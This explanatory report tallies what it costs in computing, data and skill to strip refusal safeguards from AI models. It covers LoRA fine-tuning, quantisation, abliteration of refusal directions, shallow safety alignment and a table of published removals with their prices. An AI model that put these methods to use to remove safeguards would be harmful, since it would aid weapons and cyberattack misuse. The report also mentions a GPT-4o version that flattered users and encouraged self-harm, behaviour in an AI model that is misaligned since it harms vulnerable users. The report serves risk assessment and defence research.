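# What it costs to strip the safeguards from an AI model: money, computing, data and skill

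## What does an attacker have to pay for?

Companies that build large AI models train them to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a cyberattack or a weapon. Some also publish their models for anyone to download, and a person with a copy can change it so that it stops refusing. Researchers have been measuring what this takes since at least 2023. The costs they have published range from less than a dollar to about $200. These figures are hard to compare because one may cover a few minutes of rented computing and another a whole project, including its data.

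### What a download contains

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that set how strongly the nodes of its neural network affect each other. Training adjusts these numbers, which then determine how the model responds to any input. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download, run and change. Most developers of such models don't release their training data and code, so specialists tend to avoid the looser term "open source".

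The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the options for releasing a model as a scale. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Further along, customers use it through an app or send it requests from their own software, and some companies let customers train their own version. Further still, people can download the model's weights. A company can make a model more open at any time, but it cannot recall weights that people already have.

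A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training. Over weeks or months, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not consistently refuse requests.

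After pretraining, further training shapes how the model behaves. Safety training is the part that teaches it to refuse harmful requests, but the knowledge from pretraining mostly stays in the weights. Safety training takes a good deal of labour. Volkov (2024) noted in *Badllama 3* that Meta hires hundreds of people to assess its models' answers. Stripping means changing a model's weights so that it no longer refuses but remains useful, since an attacker gains nothing from a model that answers every request with nonsense.

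### Safeguards around the model

A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from helping with harm, whether trained into its weights or added around it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* distinguishes defences inside the model from those outside it, such as filters that block dangerous requests and answers. A closed model's filters run on the company's computers, out of users' reach, but whoever runs an open-weight model can leave them off. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such tools trivial to disable. The Institute still considers them useful against accidents and unsophisticated users. For anyone else, they add almost nothing to the cost of an attack, so the costs worth measuring are those of undoing the safeguards trained into the weights.

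A company that keeps its model's weights private can also check who its customers are, watch for misuse and withdraw a faulty model. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

Removing the safeguards from a closed model can also be cheap if its owner sells fine-tuning as a service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an attack that undid safety training through OpenAI's service with ten examples for less than 20 cents, and concludes that limits on open weights do not address the more basic weakness. But the company still holds the altered copy, and it can inspect the customer's data or close the account. Casper and colleagues note, however, that detecting harmful data that a customer has disguised remains an open problem.

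### Changing the weights

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small, chosen set of data. Businesses use it to adapt a model to tasks such as legal drafting or medical notes, while an attacker trains the model on examples in which it complies with requests it would normally refuse. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and the computer has to store several working values for each one besides the weight itself, so memory tends to run out first. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical study by the AI company Thinking Machines, full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many processors as running the same model.

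LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that saves memory by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights fixed. For a large table of weights W, the add-on is the product of two thin tables, B and A, and the model uses W + BA. Hu, Shen and colleagues tested this on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in *LoRA* (2021). Training memory fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the saved file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Thinking Machines found that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning from small and medium-sized datasets but falls behind when the dataset exceeds the add-on's capacity. Stripping safeguards uses small datasets, so an attacker probably loses little by using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning.

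Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits each, so that a model fits in less memory. At the usual 16 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, put the memory requirement at 70 to 80 gigabytes with 8 bits and at least 35 with 4. Combining quantisation with LoRA makes it possible to train on much smaller machines. Dettmers (2023), in *QLoRA*, fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on a single 48-gigabyte processor. Smaller models can be fine-tuned on a home computer. At 16 bits, the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model in *AQLoRA* (2026) take up 27.5 gigabytes, too much for a 24-gigabyte consumer graphics card. With quantised weights, the whole fine-tuning run needed 12 to 14 gigabytes.

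Abliteration edits weights to suppress a model's internal signal for refusal, without ordinary training. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared the internal activity of 13 open chat models on harmful and harmless requests, and found in each a single pattern that accompanied refusal. When they edited the weights to prevent this pattern, refusals fell sharply, while most scores for general ability barely changed. The method needs no sample answers to harmful requests, but it does need computing to run the model and choose among candidate edits. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that refusal is more complex than it looked in 2024. It covers eleven sets of refusals, each with a distinct internal pattern, and some components of refusal survived the removal of one pattern. A thorough edit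 may therefore take more work than the first result suggested.

### The kinds of cost

Computing is the easiest cost to price, because cloud companies rent it out by the hour. The usual unit is the GPU-hour, which is one graphics processor working for one hour. A new processor does more work in an hour than an old one, so some studies instead count FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations on decimal numbers.

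The attacker also needs enough memory. A slow processor only delays the work, but one with too little memory may not be able to start, and the attacker then has to find a bigger machine or spread the model over several. The difference between computing and memory requirements is clearest in mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each piece of text. This reduces the amount of computing, but the machine still has to hold all the parameters in memory.

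Fine-tuning also needs examples, which somebody has to write, generate or find, though a few may be enough. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse techniques designed to resist this kind of attack. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much the need for data can hold attackers back. Much presumably depends on the aim, since examples of a model complying are easier to get than expert material on a subject the model never learned.

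For expertise, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, sort people into four tiers:

- ordinary users, who do not modify weights and rely on ready-made tools;
- skilled developers, who can apply public LoRA and model-editing tools on a single machine;
- professional teams, with the engineering capacity for full fine-tuning; and
- well-resourced actors, whose staff, data and computing compare with those of a model developer.

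These tiers rank skill with AI models. Doing harm with a stripped model's answers may take quite different skills. A low price for stripping a model also doesn't show how much uplift it gives, which is how much further it gets a person towards a harmful goal than they would get without it.

The attacker also has to pay for failed attempts. A change to the weights may leave many refusals in place or damage the model, and the attacker has to test the result to find out. The tests can mislead, too. Volkov points out that the standard score, the attack success rate, counts attempts to reply, so a model that produces gibberish can score well. Results also vary by chance. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reports ten removals that were each run twice, from different random starting points. The share of harmful requests that a model still refused afterwards varied from run to run with a standard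 deviation of 9.2 percentage points. An attacker who stops after one run may end up with a noticeably worse model than one who makes several and keeps the best, but the second attacker also has to pay for the discarded runs.

Researchers who test defences have to decide beforehand how much computing, data and time the attacker gets, and how many attempts. These limits make up the attack budget. Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to undo a safeguard when the attacker can change the model's weights. A claim that a model is tamper-resistant means little unless the reader knows the attack budget used in the test.

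The risk of detection is harder to express in money. A person who asks a closed model for help with a crime does so through an account, on computers that the company can monitor. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists misuse that nobody can monitor among the distinctive problems of open weights. An attacker who rents computing or downloads files from a public site may still be detected, since both can leave records. Someone with a powerful enough computer at home faces very little risk after the download.

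### Who pays, and how often

An attacker pays once to strip the safeguards, but pays to run the model for as long as they use it. Stripping hardly changes the running cost. A user can merge a LoRA add-on into the original weights, and the model then runs at its original speed. It also needs as much memory as before, because the 35-megabyte file that Hu and colleagues saved works only with the 350-gigabyte model. For a small model on a home computer, the running cost is mostly electricity. It can be a serious obstacle with the largest open-weight models, which Tse and colleagues argue take so much computing and expertise to run and fine-tune that the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors.

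They also describe how the other tiers can avoid part of this. A professional team can strip a model and publish the result for ordinary users to download. With LoRA, the team can share just an add-on instead of the whole model. The one Volkov describes takes up less than 100 megabytes and works on any copy of the original. Only the team pays for the stripping, though everyone who uses the model still pays each month to run it.

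| Cost | Person who strips the model | Person who downloads the result |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Removal, test runs, then use | Use only |
| Memory | Enough to change the model and to run it | Enough to run it |
| Data | Training examples or test requests | None |
| Expertise | Choosing a method and checking the result | Installing a model |
| Failed attempts | Every discarded run | Downloads that turn out to be badly made |
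| Exposure | Renting computing, publishing the result | Finding and fetching a copy |

Hosting sites can take stripped models down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier to casual misuse, though motivated people can still find copies elsewhere. Because stripped models can be shared, a typical attacker's ability to strip a given model matters less than whether anyone who can do it is willing to publish the result.

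### What a price of $200 includes

Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of several models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, on a budget of less than $200. This paid for generating training data and renting one processor, but not for the researchers' labour. They also acknowledge support from a computing cluster belonging to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. To check the result, the team also wrote a new test, and an annotator read all 886 of the largest model's answers to it.

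The next year Volkov reported stripping the safeguards from another model with 70 billion parameters for under $2.50. This figure covers only the final run, which used datasets left over from the two earlier projects in the same series. The price fell from $200 partly because the methods were faster and partly because the new figure covers fewer expenses. The lower price is fair for somebody who already has the data and a working method. A newcomer would have to add the cost of getting both, which is mostly hours of skilled work for which neither paper includes a figure.

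Project totals can mislead in the opposite direction, by overstating the computing that one attack needs. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) used about 600 GPU-hours on a machine with eight large processors to try edits of several strengths on 24 models, which ranged from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. That averages 25 GPU-hours per model, a figure that probably fits none of them well. An attacker who wanted a single small model would need only a tiny fraction of the total.

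## Why does removal need so little computing?

The amount of computation in a training run depends mostly on the size of the model and the amount of text. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The standard estimate is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, calculated the figure of six operations per parameter per token by counting the steps in training. When a model processes a token, it multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much work, or four more operations. The estimate leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text, but this is a small share of the total in large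 models.

For a mixture-of-experts model, *UberWeb* (2026) counts only the active parameters, the ones the model uses for a given token. A model with a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active, therefore takes half as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 70 billion, but it needs far more memory.

### A worked example

Suppose an attacker fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on one million tokens, or about 5,000 question-and-answer pairs of 200 tokens each. The computing required would be roughly 6 × 70 billion × 1 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is a worked estimate and not a measurement from any study.

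How long this takes depends on the processor. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU's AI Act list a theoretical peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for the H100, a widely rented data-centre processor. Training never reaches that peak, and the Commission assumes half of it in its examples. At a slightly more cautious rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the run takes 1,050 seconds, or about 18 minutes.

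An H100 cost $2.95 per hour in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that rate the run costs 86 cents. Prices differ between sellers, and the median advertised price in October was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), which would bring the cost to $1.03. The run would have cost less than $2 even in the second half of 2023, when the price index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* stood at $6.62.

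*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on a family of open-weight models, reports pretraining on about 15 trillion tokens. Pretraining a 70-billion-parameter model on that much data takes 15 million times as much computation as the attacker's run.

| | Fine-tuning on 1 million tokens | Pretraining on 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
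| Time on one H100 | 18 minutes | 500 years |
| Rental at $2.95 per hour | $0.86 | $12.9 million |

Both columns cover a single successful run and leave out data, staff and failed attempts. The estimate is also rough, because LoRA needs fewer than six operations per parameter, since it doesn't calculate changes to the fixed weights, while quantised weights add some work. The Commission accepts a 30% error in developers' estimates, which would change the attacker's bill by about $0.25.

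A real case used close to the estimated amount of computing. Volkov needed 45 minutes to strip the safeguards from a model with 70 billion parameters on one A100, an older processor. The Commission assumes that an A100 performs about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice, so 45 minutes amounts to roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The match is partly luck, since one million tokens was a round number chosen for the example.

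Such small runs also fall far below the thresholds regulators have set. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, from the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that under the EU's guidelines a person who modifies a model may take on the legal duties of a provider. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. The attacker in the example would have to train on five million times as much text to reach that level.

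### What safety training changes

A million tokens is too little text to teach a model much about a new subject. Stripping the safeguards doesn't require teaching it one, because the model already has the knowledge and safety training has mainly changed whether it answers.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, put 330 harmful requests to the base and safety-trained versions of two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma. Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests as a base model and 0% after safety training. For Gemma, the 
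figures were 85% and 2%.

Studies of models' internal workings suggest that scores are low after safety training because the model has stopped using its dangerous knowledge, not because it has lost it. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* reviews several of these studies. In one, a common training method left a model's ability to write toxic text in place and taught the model to bypass it. Another traced safety behaviour to about 3% of a model's parameters, which were separate from those that made it useful. An attacker can therefore change the safety parameters without making the model much less useful. This does not apply to a model that never learned the dangerous material, because the attacker has nothing to recover.

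### Refusal in the first few tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so an answer that opens with "I cannot" will probably continue as a refusal. When Qi and colleagues tested the safety-trained Llama 2, 96% of its answers to harmful requests opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers then made the base model, which had no safety training, start its answers with such a phrase. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. So a model can look safe in a test after learning little more than how to begin a refusal.

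To check for this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each safety-trained model with its base model, token by token, on a set of harmful answers. The two versions made very different predictions for the first few tokens and similar ones after that. They call this shallow safety alignment and attribute it to how developers train models. People who write example refusals refuse at the start, and hardly anyone writes an answer that begins to help and then stops. Later training rewards or penalises answers that the model writes itself. Once nearly all of its answers to harmful requests open with a refusal, this training almost never covers the later part of a harmful answer.

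Shallow refusal would explain why fine-tuning works so fast. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, its share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22% after two updates to the weights, 76% after four and 88% after six. The model's predictions changed most for the first few tokens.

In another experiment, the researchers limited how far fine-tuning could shift those opening tokens. Training on the same kind of harmful examples then produced harmful answers to 4.6% of requests, compared with 89% for ordinary fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the shift in opening tokens is a cause of the harmful answers and not just a side effect of training. Companies that sell fine-tuning as a service can use the limit as a defence because they control how the training works, but someone who has downloaded the weights can train without it.

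Developers can train a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues did this with Llama 2, using artificial answers that start out harmful and then turn into a refusal. When given the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued it in 42% to 57% of cases and the retrained model in 3% to 5%. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still worked on the retrained model, though less well in several of the tests. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) goes further by changing the order of the training material. Its method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did between the 20th and the 100th token of an answer. The paper links this to better resistance when an attacker supplies the opening of an answer. The Llama 2 results give little reason to expect an equally large rise in the computing needed to remove the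 safeguards by fine-tuning.

There is also evidence that a model can detect harm throughout an answer without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open a model's turn at various points in an answer and examined the model's internal activity at those markers. The further the answer had gone, the more clearly this activity distinguished harmful from harmless text, even where the model did not refuse. The weak point appears to be the link between detecting harm and refusing, so an attacker only has to break that link.

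### One internal direction

Arditi and colleagues examined the model's internal activity. As a model processes a token, it represents the token as a list of several thousand numbers. This list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the pattern that the team found alongside refusal is a direction in that space.

The 13 models in the study had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction made them refuse far less, and adding it made them refuse even harmless requests. With the direction added, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Together, these results show that the direction helps cause refusal.

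A model with 70 billion parameters has 70 billion numbers that an attacker could change, but a direction consists of only a few thousand, and a few hundred sample requests are enough to estimate it. The model only has to read these requests, which takes two operations per parameter for each token. By the same kind of estimate as before, reading 300 requests of 50 tokens each takes a model of this size about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or five seconds on one H100. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost of stripping a model of this size at less than $5, most of which presumably goes on testing candidate edits.

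On a standard test of six Llama 2 and Qwen models, run without their developers' default instructions, the single-direction edit succeeded on only 61% to 80% of harmful requests. It also slightly lowered accuracy on a test of common misconceptions, where the largest Llama 3 model in the study dropped from 61.8 to 59.5. Arditi and colleagues present the work as proof that such a direction exists, and they don't claim to have found the best way to extract it. They also leave open whether it represents refusal itself or something closer to "harm" or "danger".

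### Several directions

Later studies have found more structure, and *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises two of them from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found that refusal can occupy a cone, a region of infinitely many directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. A trick that suppresses refusal may therefore leave the model's assessment of a request's harmfulness unchanged, which fits the results on markers in *Any-Depth Alignment*.

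*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* examines eleven sets of refusals, including some that have nothing to do with safety, such as those where the model lacks an ability or the request is unclear. The directions for safety refusals were closer to each other than to the directions for these other refusals. Although the directions differed, steering the model with each one gave a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper's explanation is that the directions share a core of internal features, while other features mainly affect the style of a refusal.

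A model may represent refusal in many directions while an attacker needs to remove only one or two. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* reviews mixed evidence on this. One study found that removing several directions worked better than removing one. Another found that a single direction was enough to control refusals triggered by safety concerns, and a third found one dominant direction in a Llama 3 model, with smaller ones that adjusted its effect.

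### What each view predicts about cost

If refusal depends on one direction, abliteration should cost a few dollars at most for any model of this size, and more of the usual safety training should make little difference. If refusal depends on several directions, the model will still refuse some requests after a simple edit. The attacker then has to try more edits, and removing each further direction may reduce the model's general ability.

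The additional attempts need little computing. Suppose the attacker tries 100 candidate edits on the 70-billion-parameter model and tests every one with 100 requests, each answered in 100 tokens. The model then writes a million tokens, which takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a third of the amount in the fine-tuning example. At the speed assumed there, this would take six minutes. Writing answers uses a processor less efficiently than training does, but even a run ten times as long would cost about $3. If refusal does occupy several directions, the extra time and skill needed to find a good edit will probably matter more to the attacker than the extra computing.

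*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* tested whether newer models resist such edits better. It compared an older and a newer release in each of five pairs, with the same search budget for both, and counted how many of 972 harmful requests each model still refused after editing. With methods that remove directions, the newer release's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher than the older one's. With a method that makes no assumption about directions, it ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher. These mixed results are hard to reconcile with the idea that removal is generally getting harder. Greater resistance also does not necessarily mean that a model has more refusal directions, since later layers can partly make up for an edit to earlier ones.

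Training models specifically to resist abliteration has had clearer effects. One defence the paper reviews spreads the refusal signal over more of the answer. With this defence, abliteration reduced refusals by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% in undefended models.

The success of fine-tuning depends much less on which view is right. The attacker doesn't need to know where refusal sits in the model, because training adjusts whatever weights make the sample answers more likely. An attacker whose edits fail can therefore fine-tune the model instead, unless the developer has also trained it to resist fine-tuning. For the model in the example, fine-tuning costs about a dollar in computing.

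## What have published removals cost?

Since October 2023, researchers have been publishing the costs of stripping safeguards from AI models. The early papers give prices because they were meant to show that a small budget was enough. Later studies mostly have other aims, such as finding out how dangerous a model is without its safeguards, and mention computing time or data in passing.

The 20-cent attack that *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), by Qi, Zeng and colleagues. Qi also led the later work on shallow safety alignment. The team used OpenAI's fine-tuning service on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, and also fine-tuned a small open-weight Llama 2 model. Two studies from 2025 come from FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, compares the dangerous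 abilities of ten open-weight models before and after their safeguards were removed. For *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned closed models from three companies and two open-weight models. Microsoft (2026) reported that training on a single request was enough to strip the safeguards from 15 models.

Each team used its own test requests and its own definition of a harmful answer, so the last column of the table shows roughly how complete each removal was but can't be used to rank the methods.

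| Date | Study | Model | Computing | Data | Price, and what it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo (closed) | OpenAI's service | 10 examples | Under $0.20, OpenAI's charge for the run | Harmful answers rose from 2% to 89% |
| Oct 2023 | Qi and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Five updates to the weights | 10 examples | – | Harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 50% |
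| Oct 2023 | Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2, 70 billion | One processor | About 5,000 examples | Under $200, for renting the processor and generating data | Refusals fell from 95% to 0.6% |
| July 2024 | Volkov | Llama 3, 8 billion | One A100 for 5 minutes | Datasets from earlier projects | Under $0.50, for the final run | Answers on chemical and biological weapons and drugs rose from 4% to 96% |
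| July 2024 | Volkov | Llama 3, 70 billion | One A100 for 45 minutes | The same datasets | Under $2.50, for the final run | Answers on the same subjects rose from 7% to 96% |
| July 2025 | Dombrowski and colleagues | Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, 0.5 to 405 billion | Up to eight H100s | 51 examples | – | Llama 3's answers on biological weapons rose from under 5%, for most sizes, to as much as 95% |
| July 2025 | Murphy and colleagues | Closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Providers' services, 1.5 to 4 hours | 100 harmful examples | $50 on average, for one job | Close to the maximum harmfulness score |
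| July 2025 | Murphy and colleagues | Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, 8 billion | H100s for 15 minutes | 10 to 100 harmful examples | – | Little refusal left in the strongest attacks |
| Feb 2026 | Microsoft | 15 models | – | One request | – | All 15 lost their safety behaviour |
| Nov 2026 | *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* | Ten models, 4 to 32 billion | One processor | A few hundred requests | – | After its best edit, each model still refused between 0.6% and 27% of harmful requests |

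### What the early prices bought

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the $200 that Lermen and colleagues spent as $200 of computing, but part of the money went on generating training examples. The paper also lists three other early removals. Gade and colleagues removed the safeguards from the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Yang and colleagues needed only about 100 examples, and Zhan and colleagues worked on a closed model through its fine-tuning service.

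For $200, Lermen and colleagues cut the model's refusals from 744 to 5 on a set of 783 harmful requests. The altered model's scores on two multiple-choice tests, one of general knowledge and one of common sense, each rose by a percentage point. An attacker could have avoided some refusals for free, without any training. On another set of requests, a simple change of wording lowered the original Llama 2 models' refusal rates to between 35% and 55%. The training removed most of the remaining refusals and produced a model that no longer needed the special wording.

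Volkov's paper gives three different times for removing the safeguards from the smaller Llama 3 model, one for each set-up. The standard method took 5 minutes on an A100 and 30 minutes on a T4, a much slower processor that anyone could use for free through a Google service. The abstract's figure of one minute is for newer methods, which Volkov found to be three to five times as fast.

The times for the 70-billion-parameter model are harder to reconcile. The abstract gives 30 minutes, while the main text gives 45 minutes for the standard method. A three- to fivefold speed-up would have cut 45 minutes to 9–15 minutes, so the newer methods seem to have saved less time on the larger model. The 45-minute figure is safer to quote because the paper gives a method and a price for it.

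Volkov's prices are upper limits. The larger model's bill implies a rental rate of at most $3.33 per hour. At that rate, five minutes would cost 28 cents. Removing the safeguards with standard fine-tuning also lowered scores on a short test of school mathematics, from 76% to 68% for the smaller model and from 92% to 87% for the larger one. The other scores rose or fell by less than five points.

### Did the cost fall from hundreds of hours to minutes?

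Volkov's introduction claims that the computing needed to remove safety training fell from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. Volkov measured only the last of these. The figure for 2023 comes from private communication about the project by Gade and colleagues. The figure for 2022 is an estimate based on Alpaca, a Stanford project that taught a base model with 7 billion parameters to follow instructions. This took 24 GPU-hours, and Volkov scaled it up to a model with 65 billion parameters:

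24 × 65 ÷ 7 ≈ 223 GPU-hours

Nobody removed any safeguards in the Stanford run. It used the first generation of Llama, which Qi and colleagues describe as having no safety training. The project dates from 2023, not 2022.

Teaching a base model to follow instructions takes far more computing than removing a finished model's refusals, whatever the year. *Token Buncher* (2025), a paper on defending models against harmful fine-tuning, compares its attacks, which took 1 to 1.83 GPU-hours, with instruction training from scratch, which takes 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours, or roughly 270 to 1,400 times as many. Alpaca's 24 GPU-hours are 288 times the five minutes Volkov needed to remove refusals from a model of about the same size. Because the two tasks differ this much within a single year, most of the apparent fall since 2022 probably comes from comparing different tasks.

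Part of the fall also comes from smaller models. Volkov compares models with similar scores on a general-knowledge test, so the series goes from 65 billion parameters to 13 billion and then to 8 billion. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model takes about an eighth as much computation per token as fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter one. Because developers have trained better small models, an attacker who needs a certain level of ability can use this much less computation, but one who wants the most capable model available doesn't benefit.

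The tens of hours in 2023 depended on how much data the attacker used. Gade and colleagues used about 18,000 question-and-answer pairs. In the same year, Qi and colleagues undid much of Llama 2's safety training with 100 examples or fewer. By the standard formula, computation for 100 examples would take less than a minute on an A100, assuming 200 tokens per example and several passes through the data, so removal in minutes was already possible in 2023.

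Volkov expected costs to fall by another factor of 2 to 10 in 2025. Later studies don't show whether they did. Murphy and colleagues took 15 minutes on newer processors for models with 8 billion parameters, compared with Volkov's five minutes, but they were not trying to set a record. There is little reason to try, since reducing a 50-cent cost tenfold would save only 45 cents.

This may also be why recent papers on open-weight models seldom give a price in dollars. Their computing times are easy to convert. At the November 2026 rate of $2.95 per hour for an H100, the 15 minutes would cost 74 cents per processor. The attacks in *Token Buncher* would cost between $2.95 and $5.40 on the same kind of processor. Like Volkov's prices, these figures cover a single run.

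### How many examples does it take?

Qi and colleagues compared runs on 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples. They tested each model on 330 requests from 11 categories of prohibited use and had another model, GPT-4, score the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share of answers that got a 5.

| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
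| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

Ten examples removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards almost as well as 100 did. The Llama model needed more than ten, but going from 50 to 100 made no difference. According to Qi and colleagues, developers use thousands or millions of examples for safety training, so an attacker needs far less data than a defender.

Later work supports this. Murphy and colleagues found that as few as ten harmful examples could remove almost all refusals. Microsoft's result with one request covers several model families, including Google's Gemma and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. Using one request instead of 50 saves the attacker some data collection but not necessarily any computing, which depends on how much text the model processes during training, not on the number of different examples.

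Fine-tuning can remove some safety training even when nobody intends it to. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same two models on ordinary, harmless instructions of the kind businesses use. The share of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2, which is still far from a full removal of the safeguards.

Fine-tuning on a very small dataset may still make a model's answers worse. Dombrowski and colleagues gave their models 100 harmless trivia questions and had another model rate the answers. Fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals, with smaller losses in larger models. Abliteration caused almost no loss. Multiple-choice tests of the same fine-tuned models had shown no such loss. Lermen and colleagues also used multiple-choice tests to conclude that fine-tuning did no harm, so their model may have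 been worse at writing answers than its scores suggest.

### Does a larger model cost more to strip?

The FAR.AI toolkit study covers the widest range of model sizes. Dombrowski and colleagues tested five Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and five Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They tried to remove the safeguards by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, and separately by abliteration.

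The team then measured willingness and knowledge separately. For willingness, they wrote a test of 1,111 dangerous questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and counted how many each model would answer. For knowledge, they used an existing set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on related subjects. These questions are harmless in themselves, so even a model with its safeguards intact rarely refuses them. Multiplying the two results gives a rough measure of what an attacker could get out of the model:

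effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is the difference between this number before and after removal.

The Llama 3 models' accuracy on biology rose with size from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Most of the original models answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous questions, while stripped ones answered up to 95%. If the smallest and largest models both answered 95% after removal, multiplying accuracy by compliance would give them scores of 0.52 and 0.81, compared with less than 0.05 for most of the originals. In both model families, the gap between the original and stripped models' scores widened with size, which the team attributes to larger models giving more accurate answers once they stop refusing.

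The measure is crude. A model that knew nothing would still get a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right by guessing. A model may also do well on harmless questions but badly on dangerous ones, in which case the product overstates the danger. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), a shorter account of the work, notes that the small datasets may not bring out everything a model can do, so the product could also understate the danger. The researchers tested only two model families, neither trained to resist tampering.

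The study gives no prices. The researchers had eight H100s, but their software could not strip the 405-billion-parameter model on them because the model was too large to fit into memory. They fine-tuned a quantised copy with separate code and omitted abliteration for that model. By the standard formula, one pass through 51 examples of 200 tokens takes a model of this size about a minute of computation on a single H100. Renting eight H100s costs $23.60 per hour at the November 2026 rate, so four hours would cost $94. For a model this large, the attacker's bill depends mostly on the size of the machine and very little on the amount of training.

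A larger model doesn't necessarily take more attempts, either. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested abliteration on Llama models of several sizes and found that the number of candidate edits did not need to increase with model size. Each attempt still takes more computation on a larger model, which needs more for every token.

### Closed models with a fine-tuning service

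Stripping the safeguards from a closed model through its provider's fine-tuning service is also cheap. Qi and colleagues paid less than 20 cents in 2023, and Murphy and colleagues paid an average of $50 per job in 2025. The later jobs used different models and much more text, which providers charge for by amount, so the increase doesn't show that safeguards became 250 times stronger.

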